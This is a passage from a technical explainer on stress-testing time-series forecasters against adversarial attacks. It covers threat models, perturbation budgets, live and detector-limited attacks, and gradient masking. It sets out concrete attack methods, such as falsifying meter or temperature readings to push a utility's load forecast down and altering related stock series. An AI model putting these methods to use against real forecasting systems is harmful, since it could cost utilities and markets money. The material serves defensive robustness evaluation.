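| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing models with the same architecture is the fairer way to measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs. This comparison is still imperfect because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from other projects, which may have used different training methods or data. The gaps also reflect only existing methods, and better ones could close much of them if Yang and colleagues are right.

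### The measured effect in forecasting

Anand and Pappas fine-tuned their Spacetime forecaster on attacked inputs from three more datasets. They limited the attacker with a detector that flags unusual inputs rather than a fixed ε. The table compares errors before and after fine-tuning, under attacks of the same ℓ2 size.

| Dataset | Clean MAE | Attacked MAE | Increase caused by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
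| River Flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US Births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |
| San Francisco Traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |

On River Flow, fine-tuning lowered the error both with and without the attack, but the attack added almost twice as much error as before. Relative degradation rose from 14% to 37%. The model did better under attack only because it had become more accurate in general.

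Fine-tuning used only about 1% of the data, so a 31% drop in clean error suggests that the original River Flow model was poorly trained. As in their electricity experiment, Anand and Pappas did not check how much the model would have improved with extra training on clean inputs. They also tested on only 50 windows per dataset.

On San Francisco Traffic, fine-tuning made a small trade-off, raising clean error by 5.6% and lowering attacked error by 5.4%. Attacked error was still about five times clean error afterward. On US Births, the attack did almost no damage before or after fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about robustness.

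Adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more when the attack budget is larger. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) forecast wireless traffic under attacks that could change readings by 10% to 40% of the data's full range. They compared adversarially trained forecasters with a system that detects altered inputs, cleans them and passes them to an ordinary forecaster. The system's MSE was up to 2.71 times lower on clean data and up to 2.51 times lower on attacked data.

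The system avoids much of the loss in accuracy because it can send clean inputs to a forecaster trained for accuracy. But the paper describes an attack on the undefended forecaster, so an attacker who also tried to fool the detector might do more damage.

There is less evidence for pretrained forecasters, and Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work. But their results suggest that a forecaster can be as accurate as TimesFM without being as fragile. On Loop Seattle, Jena Weather and US Births, UniTS matched TimesFM's clean error to two decimal places and was far harder to attack. The black-box attack, which has no access to the model's gradients, raised UniTS's error by at most 4% on these datasets, so UniTS's advantage does not seem to come only from misleading gradients.

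## What must be stated about the attacker before testing?

Adversarial error depends on both the model and the attacker, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the tester states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The five-reading forecaster described earlier predicts 2.25 kW when the true value is 2.15 kW, a squared error of 0.01. An attacker who can change every reading by up to 0.1 kW and wants the largest possible error can raise the squared error to 0.0576. With the same goal and limit but access to only the latest reading, the attacker can raise it to 0.0324. If the attacker can change every reading but wants a low forecast, the attack succeeds in lowering the forecast to 2.11 kW, but the squared error falls to 0.0016, so the model looks more accurate than it did before the attack.

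Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. A developer who claims only that a forecaster is "robust" can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can defeat the same claim by setting every reading to zero. Once the developer states limits, both the developer and critics have to respect them. If the claim covers changes of up to 0.1 kW per reading, an attack that changes readings by 0.3 kW may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

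The tester should write the threat model before seeing any results, because the choice of attacker can change which model has the lowest error. Each of the three simple forecasters compared earlier has the lowest error at some attack budget, so a tester who picks the budget afterwards can make any of them rank first.

### Origins of the practice

Security researchers described attackers by their goal, knowledge and capability (what data they can manipulate and how) before anyone attacked deep image classifiers. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past linear filters while leaving the message readable. They ask a system's designer to specify all three attributes, write the best attack as an optimisation problem, and simulate it before deployment. Carlini and colleagues use the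 same three headings.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since published a common vocabulary. Its voluntary taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists six capabilities:

- control of training data
- control of the model's parameters
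- control of test data, which means the inputs to a finished model
- control of source code
- access to the model through queries
- limited control over the labels in the training data, which restricts some poisoning attacks

The taxonomy includes regression, but it describes attacks on a trained model's inputs mainly as attempts to change the predicted class. Someone testing a forecaster must therefore define the attacker's goal with little help from the taxonomy.

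### The goal

An attacker may want forecasts to be wrong in any direction, or may profit only if they are too high or too low. A power trader who wants a utility to buy too little in advance gains nothing from a forecast that is too high. An attacker may also want the whole forecast to follow a particular path. Zhang and colleagues build such targets from the model's own forecast, on the reasoning that attackers often prefer subtle, systematic shifts, which are hard to notice but add up. If ŷₕ is the original forecast for step h, the target is

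targetₕ = a · ŷₕ + c(h)

where a stretches or reverses the forecast and c(h) adds an amount that can differ between steps. The table applies their four patterns to an invented three-hour forecast of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2 kW.

| Pattern | Settings | Example | Target (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a > 0, c = 0 | a = 1.1 | 2.20, 2.64, 2.42 |
| Flipping | a < 0, c = 0 | a = −1, applied to deviations from 2.2 kW | 2.4, 2.0, 2.2 |
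| Drift | a = 1, c = b · h | b = 0.1 | 2.1, 2.6, 2.5 |
| Local offset | a = 1, c non-zero at chosen steps | +0.5 at the second hour | 2.0, 2.9, 2.2 |

The flipping example uses deviations from the average because reversing the raw values would give negative consumption.

A model may resist one attack goal better than another. For example, an attacker might find it easy to shift a model's forecasts upwards by a constant but hard to flip them. A local offset at the evening peak may also cost a utility more than a larger error at night.

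### Knowledge

Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all of these. An attacker who lacks the parameters may collect similar data, train a substitute model and compute the attack on the substitute. Keeping the parameters secret then gives limited protection, as the substitute-model attack on the Swiss load forecasters showed.

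Biggio and Roli also point out that even "black-box" attackers know what task the system performs, and so roughly what data it uses. Anyone attacking a load forecaster can guess that it uses past load and probably temperature. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers use labels such as white-box, grey-box and black-box for slightly different threat models.

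A list of what the attacker has is therefore clearer than a label. For their attack on forecasters based on language models, Liu, Jiang and colleagues specify that the attacker can query the model but has no training data, no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of the true future values.

An attack is weaker when the attacker does not know the true future values. In the five-reading example, an attacker who does not know that the true value will be 2.15 kW can still move the forecast by 0.14 kW, but cannot tell which direction increases the error. Choosing at random gives an average squared error of 0.0296, about half the worst case of 0.0576. A test that gives the attack the true outcomes represents a stronger attacker than one who has to guess, so the threat model should include this knowledge.

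How much else to grant the attacker depends partly on the model. If a deployment uses TimesFM with its released parameters, the attacker effectively has white-box access, but still needs to see the input window. For a model that a utility trained privately, the cautious assumption comes from cryptography, where designers keep the key secret but assume that everyone knows the method. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences, accepting a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. A fixed secret offset added to every forecast would fail this test, because an attacker who knows roughly what the forecast should be can estimate the offset and subtract it.

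### Access to series, sensors and moments

A load forecaster may read the total of many meters, and the attacker may control only some of them. If someone controls 50 of 1,000 similar meters and changes each reading by 10%, the total changes by only 0.5%. Tests often assume that the attacker can edit the model's inputs directly. An attacker who could change the total by 10% would be much more powerful than one who could change only those 50 meters by 10%.

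The threat model also has to state which time steps the attacker can change. Someone who took over a meter yesterday cannot falsify last week's readings if the utility has already stored them. Someone who falsifies a meter enters one value per reading, whereas someone who intercepts data on its way to the model could send a different value each time the model uses the same reading. This difference can dominate the result, as it did when Su and colleagues attacked TimesNet on traffic data.

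An attacker may not need to alter the target series. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, study indirect attacks, which alter a few related series to change the forecast of another. In their example, an attacker who wants to distort the forecast for one stock invests in selected other stock indices whose prices the model also uses as inputs. This is arguably harder to detect than manipulating the stock itself.

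Their forecaster predicts a probability distribution, and the attacker tries to bring its average close to a chosen target t:

minimise over δ: ‖ E[χ(z) | x + δ] − t ‖²

Here z stands for the future values, and χ(z) is whatever the attacker cares about, such as the next value of the target series. The attack must satisfy three conditions: no reading changes by more than a fixed amount, at most κ series change, and the target series stays as it was. Checking every possible set of κ series would take too long, so the method uses a shortcut:

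1. It runs PGD on all the series without limiting how many may change.
2. It adds up the absolute changes to each series other than the target.
3. It keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and discards the rest.

In one example, changing only the fifth series moved the forecast for the first series far from the true value. A second version of the attack randomly chooses which series to alter, using a learned distribution, which makes the attack harder to detect.

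Chen and colleagues' attack on the Swiss load forecasters was also indirect, because it altered the temperature data but not the load history. Checks on load data alone would not have caught it. A forecaster that uses only its own series is immune to indirect attacks, though it may still be sensitive to direct ones. Adding related series may improve accuracy, but it also gives attackers more inputs to alter, and a test that alters only the target series will miss attacks on those inputs.

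### Forecast time or training time

All the attacks described so far change the inputs to a finished model, and security researchers call them evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data instead, so the developer trains a worse model. Zhao notes that a defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against the other.

A constant forecast ignores its input window, so no evasion attack can affect it. But an attacker who can change the training data can still shift it. If the constant is the average of 1,000 training values and the attacker raises one of them by 100 kW, every future forecast rises by 0.1 kW.

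In forecasting, a single false reading can distort the current forecast and later poison the model. It enters today's input window, and if the operator retrains the model every month, it later becomes training data and perhaps also a target the model learns to predict. A threat model should therefore specify whether the test covers retraining. The comparisons of forecasters described earlier did not cover retraining, so their results don't measure vulnerability to poisoning.

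### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers object that white-box attacks with tiny changes do not resemble what criminals do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of where it applies, though it accepts that not every set of rules needs to be realistic.

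For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

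Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a threat model should describe the whole system and the resources an attack requires. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. Researchers usually measure these resources by counting queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

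*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still raises this objection about systems that detect network intrusions, which are designed so that outsiders can neither inspect nor query them. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attacks.

This evidence comes from phishing, spam and network security, and it is weaker for forecasting. Investigators can examine a phishing page whether it was blocked or missed, but a forecast that an attacker has pushed 5% too low looks like an ordinary bad forecast, so an incident database might never record it. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title.

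The main reply is that a worst-case test covers weaker attackers as well. If S is the set of allowed changes, then for any change δ′ in S,

L(f(x + δ′), y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

It doesn't matter whether the attacker found δ′ with gradients, by guessing or by accident. Carlini and colleagues add that worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but a deliberate search may find it.

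However, the inequality holds only for changes inside S. An attacker who sets a meter to zero exceeds a budget of 0.1 kW, and the crude tricks in the phishing study might well exceed a small budget too. The inequality also uses the true maximum, which an attack may fail to find. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, PGD seems to have missed the maximum for TimeMoE, so its result there cannot be used as a bound.

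A high worst-case error can also overstate the danger if real attackers cannot make the changes that cause it. Carlini and colleagues call norm-based constraints "highly limited", but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. The results for overlapping windows give reason to doubt this in forecasting, because a realistic restriction on the attacker removed most of the damage.

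The two sides disagree most directly about attackers with little knowledge. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence against someone who does not know it exists. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only such attackers, because these attackers are more common. Each position suits a different decision. An operator with a fixed security budget needs to know which attacks are likely and what they cost, while someone comparing forecasters wants a result that still holds if the attacker learns more. A good compromise is to limit the attacker's access to what a real attacker could reach, and then assume the attacker has full knowledge within those limits.

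### A threat model for a day-ahead load forecaster

Suppose a utility supplies 10,000 households that each use about 1 kW, or 10 MW in total. Its model reads the last 168 hourly totals and a temperature forecast, and predicts the load for each hour of the next day. A tester might write:

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Lower the forecast for 18:00 tomorrow, so that the utility buys too little power |
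| Knowledge | The model's design, its parameters and the current inputs, but not tomorrow's load |
| Series and sensors | 500 of the 10,000 meters, but not the temperature forecast |
| Moments | The last 48 hours, with one false value per reading |
| Size of change | Up to 20% of each controlled meter's reading |
| Stage | Forecast time only |

The attacker can therefore change each of the last 48 hourly totals by up to 0.1 MW. Suppose the forecast for 18:00 is a weighted sum in which the positive weights on those 48 hours add up to 1.0 and the negative ones to −0.2. The absolute weights on the earlier hours add up to 0.6, and each degree of forecast temperature changes the result by 0.15 MW. The attacker can then lower the forecast by at most 0.1 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 0.12 MW. In the next table, one element changes at a time.

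| Change to the threat model | Question the test now answers | Largest shift at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | How large a shortfall can this attacker cause? | 0.12 MW down |
| Goal: the largest error in either direction | How inaccurate can the forecast become? | 0.12 MW up or down |
| Knowledge: no parameters, so the attacker simply lowers all 500 meters | How much harm does a plausible guess do? | 0.08 MW down |
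| Moments: all 168 hours | What if the attacker has controlled the meters for a week? | 0.18 MW down |
| Series: only the temperature forecast, by up to 2°C | How much harm can an indirect attack do? | 0.30 MW down |
| Stage: training data as well | How far can false data distort the model itself? | Unknown without retraining |

For this forecaster, the utility would gain more from protecting its temperature feed than from securing the 500 meters, but a test under the original threat model would not show this. The last row has no figure because poisoned data would change the model's weights. To get one, the tester would have to refit the model on partly falsified training data and compare its forecasts with those of the original.

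## Which changes to the input history should the test allow?

A test should allow every change that the attacker in the threat model could make to the real data, and no others. These changes form the set S in the definition of adversarial error. A perturbation budget ε is not enough to define S, though many testers use it alone. An attack can stay within ε while using future data, giving one meter reading two different values, or creating inputs that the forecasting system could never receive.

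### Units and scaling

An absolute limit, such as 0.1 kW per reading, suits a sensor whose known noise does not grow with the load. A percentage limit suits an attacker who makes a meter under-report by a fixed share. Su and colleagues let each reading change by up to 10% of its value, so a reading of 2 kW can change by 0.2 kW, but one of 0.02 kW can change by only 0.002 kW. A solar panel's output at night is zero and cannot change at all, so the test leaves out an attacker who reports fake output at night.

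A percentage limit also depends on the scale's zero point. At 1°C, a 10% limit allows a change of 0.1°C. The same temperature is 33.8°F, and 10% of that is 3.38°F, or about 1.9°C. In kelvin, the limit would be about 27 K, which is a change of 27°C. Standardising a series also moves the zero, because it subtracts the mean. A reading equal to the mean becomes zero, so a 10% limit on standardised data would allow no change to it, however many kilowatts it represents.

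Negative readings cause another problem. The update formula that Su and colleagues print multiplies the direction of each step by the reading itself, so a negative reading reverses the step, which then tends to lower the error. A tester who applies the formula to standardised data should multiply by the absolute value of the reading instead.

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input window so that series of different scales get comparable limits. But variance has squared units, so how strict the limit is depends on the unit of measurement. The table shows this for an invented load series with a standard deviation of 500 kW.

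| Limit on each reading | Series stored in kW | Series stored in MW |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 100 kW | 100 kW | 0.1 MW = 100 kW |
| 10% of a 2,000 kW reading | 200 kW | 0.2 MW = 200 kW |
| 0.25 × standard deviation | 125 kW | 0.125 MW = 125 kW |
| 0.25 × variance | 62,500 kW | 0.0625 MW = 62.5 kW |

With variance scaling, storing the same series in kilowatts instead of megawatts allows the attacker to make changes a thousand times larger relative to the series' standard deviation. This makes results hard to compare across datasets. Unless the series have been rescaled first, ε = 1 allows changes of 0.1 standard deviations on a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 standard deviations on a series with a standard deviation of 100. The scaling does not favour any model in the comparison of pretrained forecasters, since all of them faced the same limits on a given dataset.

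Multiplying ε by the standard deviation expresses the limit in the data's own units. The tester should calculate the standard deviation once, from the training data. If it is calculated separately for each window, a reading that appears in both a calm and a volatile window has a smaller limit in the calm one.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues rescale household power data to a 0–1 range using the minimum and maximum of an initial stretch of data. If power in that stretch ranges from 0 to 8 kW, their smallest budget, 0.05, equals 0.4 kW, which may exceed a household's entire use at night. A single spike in the initial stretch would increase the budget in kW for the whole test.

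### How many readings can change

The budget of Zhang and colleagues combines an ℓ0 limit with an ℓ∞ limit:

S = { δ : ‖δ‖₀ ≤ rL and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Here L is the length of the window and r is the share of readings that may change. For a linear forecaster, the largest possible shift is ε times the sum of the rL largest absolute weights. For a neural network, finding the best readings to change is much harder, because there are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose 32 readings out of 128. By default, the team therefore changes the latest rL readings, where the gradients were usually largest.

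Testing changes to only the latest readings can miss the worst case. The five-reading forecaster described earlier has weights of 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, from oldest to latest. If an attacker can change three readings by up to 0.1 kW each, altering the latest three shifts the forecast by 0.11 kW, but altering the second, fourth and fifth shifts it by 0.12 kW. If the threat model describes someone who took over a meter recently, the latest readings are the correct set to test. If it lets the attacker choose any three readings, testing the latest three gives only a lower bound on the largest possible shift.

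The tester should also say whether the share of readings an attacker can change applies to each window or to the whole series. An attacker who can change 10% of a series of 1,000 readings could change 100 in a row, enough to cover an entire window of 96 readings.

### One altered value per reading

The consistency rule of Su and colleagues, which gives each reading the same altered value in every window, changes the definition of adversarial error. With N windows, p for the full series of changes, and p₍ₙ₎ for the part of p that falls in window n,

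max over p of (1/N) · Σₙ L(f(xₙ + p₍ₙ₎), yₙ) ≤ (1/N) · Σₙ max over δₙ of L(f(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ)

On the left, the attacker chooses one altered series for all the windows. The error on the right is at least as high because the attacker chooses the worst change for each window separately.

To search for the best single series, their MI-TGAM attack adds up gradients across windows. Suppose that each window has three readings and that the gradients are as follows:

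| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.6 | | |
| Window 2 | | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | |
| Window 3 | | | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Sum | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

An attack that treats each window separately would lower v₂ in window 1 and raise it in window 2. The accumulated gradient is positive, so the consistent attack raises v₂ in both. This slightly reduces the error in window 1 but increases the total error. Readings near the ends of the series appear in fewer windows, so fewer gradients are added up for them.

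The method divides each round's sum by its total absolute size before adding it to the momentum from earlier rounds, so that no single round dominates. Each round then moves every reading by 1% of its value. A simpler version treats each reading separately and needs about L gradient computations per window, whereas accumulation needs only one per window in each round.

The effect of the consistency rule depends on the attacker's goal. The forecaster that extrapolates the latest trend has weights of 2 and −1. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.1 kW, they can raise every forecast by 0.3 kW without the rule. With it, the average rise over a long series is at most 0.1 kW, because each altered reading has a weight of 2 in one forecast and −1 in the next. But an attacker who only wants large errors can raise and lower alternate readings by 0.1 kW. Every forecast then moves by 0.3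 kW, up in one hour and down in the next, so the rule doesn't make these errors any smaller.

### What a live attacker can do

A consistent attack can still require knowledge of the future. When the window and horizon are each 96 hours, Su and colleagues' method changes each reading based partly on true values up to 191 hours later. A live attacker has to choose each false value from the data available so far and cannot change it later.

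The table shows what this means for the five-reading forecaster when an attacker takes over the meter and raises every new reading by 0.1 kW.

| Hours since the takeover | Rise in the forecast (kW) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 or more | 0.10 |

The rise shrinks in the fourth hour because the first false reading is now in the position with a negative weight. An attack on a separate window could achieve a rise of 0.14 kW by lowering that reading, but a live attacker has already reported a value that is too high.

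Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues designed INTARG for live attacks. The attacker knows the model's parameters but sees only a buffer of recent data. At each step, the attacker calculates a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a chosen probability, and attacks when this interval is wider than most of the recent ones.

According to the paper, INTARG attacks when the model is confident, but a wide interval normally means that the model is uncertain. The method therefore probably selects moments that are hard to forecast even without an attack. Error is measured only at the attacked steps, and the 2.42-fold increase mentioned earlier is relative to an attack that does not choose its moments, not to clean error. Part of the increase may therefore come from choosing difficult moments. Measuring the clean error at the same steps would show how much.

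A test of a live attack also needs to carry false values over from one forecast to the next. If the attack alters a whole window for one forecast and the next forecast reads the original values again, the attacker has changed past readings twice, first to falsify them and then to restore them. A simple remedy is to let the attack change only the newest reading and to keep the changed value in the buffer for all later forecasts.

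### Attacks limited by a detector

Anand and Pappas replace the fixed budget with a detector, and their attacker can make any change as long as the detector raises no more alarms than usual. They argue that the risk of detection limits real attackers more than an arbitrary norm does.

The operator chooses the alarm threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution and the detector checks them every hour, a threshold of 3.2 standard deviations gives about one false alarm a month, and 3.9 gives about one a year. A higher threshold lets the attacker shift the errors further without raising an alarm. But the attacker can't shift every error by the full threshold, because the shift adds to ordinary errors. With a threshold of 3.2, shifting every error by one standard deviation would raise the number of alarms from one to about ten a month.

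The paper tests two detectors on the hourly electricity use of one customer. One is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input window and tries to reconstruct it. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The other detector raises an alarm if the ℓ2 norm of the forecast error exceeds 400 kW. For each detector, the table gives results for models fine-tuned on attacks that evade it.

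| Detector | False alarms | ℓ2 size of attack | Clean MAE (kW) | Attacked MAE (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4–5 a month | 634 | 46.4 | 224.9 |
| Forecast error | 2–3 a year | 236 | 46.2 | 107.9 |

Anand and Pappas conclude that the autoencoder protects better, because the error under attack is lower per unit of attack size (0.35 against 0.46). But the autoencoder also lets through a much larger attack, and the resulting error is twice as high as with the forecast-error detector. For an operator, the forecast-error detector looks better here because it allows less damage and raises fewer false alarms.

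We can learn little about the model itself from the 107.9 kW figure. If the error over a 12-hour forecast has a norm of at most 400 kW, its MAE is at most 400/√12, or about 115 kW. The attack came close to this maximum, and so would an attack on any model that is easy enough to disturb. A tester who wants to compare models should therefore report how large an input change each one needed to reach that error.

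A detector may also fail to limit the size of the input change. Suppose a forecaster repeats the last value and the detector compares each new reading with the forecast. An attacker who adds another 0.01 kW every hour changes the difference by only 0.01 kW, but after 100 hours the readings are wrong by 1 kW. Anand and Pappas describe a more extreme case, in which the attack grows in a pattern that the model's encoder cancels out. If the encoder computes the latest reading minus 1.39 times the previous one, changes that grow by 39% at each step have no effect on its output after the first step. A change of 0.001 kW would grow to about 0.7 kW in 20 steps. A fixed budget or a simple check on the range of the readings would rule out such attacks, so it makes sense to combine a detector with an absolute limit.

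### Checking the real pipeline

Software often rescales data, fills in missing values or rounds numbers before passing the data to a model. An attack that changes the model's input directly can skip these steps and find changes that no false sensor reading could produce.

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* measures how much this matters in a classification task at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In the Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while a neural network classifies the signals from two radiation monitors. The software first rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then pads the start with zeros to reach 630 values.

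Suppose the software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the readings 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an attack raises the last number to 1.32, the mean is no longer 0, so no set of readings can produce this input. Rescaling with a fixed mean and standard deviation from the training data avoids this problem, because any rescaled value then corresponds to some reading. An attack can also alter the added zeros, which do not correspond to any readings.

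The CERN team ran attacks with two software packages, ART and Foolbox, then passed the altered signals through the real pipeline to see which attacks still worked. The classifier was 93.9% accurate on 296 unaltered windows. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in percent.

| What the attack took into account | Package | Reported by the package | After the pipeline check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
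| Mean and standard deviation held fixed | ART | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| Added zeros open to attack | ART | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| Full pipeline | Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Neither rescaling nor added zeros | Foolbox | 9.5 | 76.7 |

In the last row, the classifier withstood the attack on only 9.5% of windows by the package's measure. That figure is badly misleading because most of the successful attacks were impossible in practice.

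Discarding impossible attacks afterwards can make a model look more robust than it is. When the attack could alter the added zeros, accuracy after the check was 91.9%, compared with 83.8% under an attack that respected the pipeline. The first attack missed real weaknesses because it relied heavily on changes that did not count. The team solved this by placing the preprocessing in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the attack alters the original signal and its gradients take the preprocessing into account.

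The collimator study also limits how differently the two monitors can change, because the same beam affects both. Each monitor's signal can move by up to 0.10 standard deviations in a pattern shared with the other, plus up to 0.02 independently, so the two changes can differ by at most 0.04. A plain limit of 0.12 on each monitor would let them differ by 0.24. With this plain limit and the full pipeline, accuracy under the Foolbox attack fell from 79.4% to 66.9%. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster that reads several related series, such as temperatures at neighbouring weather stations.

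### Choosing the budget

The tester can base ε on sensor tolerance, detector thresholds or plausible tampering. Suppose, as before, that a utility supplies 10,000 households that each use about 1 kW, and that an attacker controls 500 of the meters.

| Basis for the limit | Calculation | Largest change to an hourly total |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, independent between meters | 3.6 × 0.01 kW × √10,000 | 0.0036 MW |
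| Sensor error shared by all meters | 1% of 10 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Tampering | 500 meters × 20% of 1 kW | 0.1 MW |
| Detector | 3.2 × a normal forecast error of 0.2 MW | 0.64 MW |

The factor of 3.6 in the first row comes from the length of the window. Three standard deviations cover 99.7% of single readings, but only about 64% of windows with 168 readings stay within that limit throughout. Covering 95% of windows takes about 3.6. The tester can then choose the budget as follows:

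1. **Set the limit in physical units.** State it in kilowatts or degrees, for the raw reading, before any rescaling.
2. **For sensor errors, measure the noise.** The CERN team analysed normal signals and chose a cautious upper limit. Errors that sensors share need a separate limit, because they do not average out.
3. **For an attacker, calculate what tampering could achieve.** Multiply the number of sensors within reach by the largest plausible change to each.
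4. **Find out what the existing checks would catch.** Add false changes to historical data and record the largest that raises no extra alarms. Include slow drifts as well as sudden jumps.
5. **Use the smaller of the tampering and detector limits.** In the example this is 0.1 MW. If the attacker controlled 5,000 meters, tampering could reach 1 MW, and the detector's 0.64 MW would become the limit.
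6. **Add the other restrictions.** State how many readings can change and when, require one value per reading, and pass every altered series through the real pipeline.
7. **Repeat the test with smaller and larger budgets.** For the collimator classifier, accuracy under attack was 87.2% at half the chosen budget, 79.4% at the chosen budget and 39.2% at twice the budget. A tester who reported only the first two figures would have missed the sharp drop just beyond them.

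## How can a tester tell that the attack was strong enough?

An attack can show that a forecaster is fragile but not that it is robust, because the error the attack finds is only a lower bound on the adversarial error. A better search might find a larger one. The five-reading forecaster from earlier has a worst squared error of 0.0576 when an attacker can change every reading by 0.1 kW. An attack that moves every reading in the right direction but stops halfway shifts the forecast by 0.07 kW, for a squared error of 0.0289. A tester who saw only that lower figure couldn't tell whether the attack had stopped early or the model was more robust.

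Some defences for image classifiers have passed tests only because the attacks were too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference appeared to work only because they disrupted the attacker's gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences, almost all of which had already been tested with attacks adapted to them. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one by choosing better among known techniques. Published tests of forecasters show some of the same problems.

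### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when damaging changes exist but the model's gradients do not lead an attack to them. "Obfuscated Gradients" describes three causes, and forecasting models can have all three.

An attack can fail because the model contains a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a forecaster rounds each reading to the nearest 0.1 kW. Changing a reading from 2.30 to 2.32 kW has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the reading, even though 2.36 kW would round up to 2.4. The tester can fix this by running the model with the rounding but calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there. This works because rounding hardly changes the value. More generally, the attack can replace any such step with a smooth approximation when it calculates gradients, and keep the real step when it calculates forecasts.

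Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, so Zhang and colleagues attacked them only with black-box methods. A smooth approximation of the binning might make a gradient attack possible. Chronos treats each bin as a token, like a word in a language model, so a tester could try interpolating between the vectors that the network stores for neighbouring bins. Until someone tries this, the low scores of Chronos under SimBA, the query-only attack, are weak evidence about its worst case. On TimesFM, the gradient attack PGD did 10 to 29 times as much damage as SimBA.

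Expert routing can also keep the gradient from showing the damage an attack could do, because a small change in the input can make a model such as TimeMoE switch to different subnetworks, called experts. For example, suppose a forecaster reads one value, 2.3 kW, which an attacker can change by up to 0.3 kW, and the true outcome is 2.15 kW.

- Above 2.1 kW, the model uses an expert that forecasts 2.25 kW for the original reading and rises by 0.1 kW for each extra kilowatt. The gradient points upwards, so PGD raises the reading to 2.6 kW, and the forecast misses by 0.13 kW.
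- Below 2.1 kW, the model uses another expert, which forecasts about 1.75 kW and misses by about 0.40 kW. The gradient at 2.3 kW gives no hint of this jump.

A random value within the budget falls below 2.1 kW one time in six, so random guessing soon outperforms PGD here. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that deliberately creates such jumps by keeping only the k largest outputs of each layer and setting the rest to zero. They had to reconsider the search method for several defences, including this one, and found that black-box attacks sometimes work better than gradient-based ones when the loss is hard to differentiate.

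The second cause is randomness. Some forecasters draw random samples to estimate a distribution, so a gradient based on one draw may point the wrong way. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this.

The third is a very long calculation, in which gradients can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. This could happen in models that forecast one step at a time and feed each forecast back in as input. TimesFM works this way, but PGD still attacked it successfully.

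### A starting point with no gradient

Forecasting has a trap of its own, which arises when the attack replaces the unknown true outcome with the model's own clean forecast. With squared error, the loss and its gradient are:

L(δ) = (1/H) · Σₕ (f(x + δ)ₕ − f(x)ₕ)²

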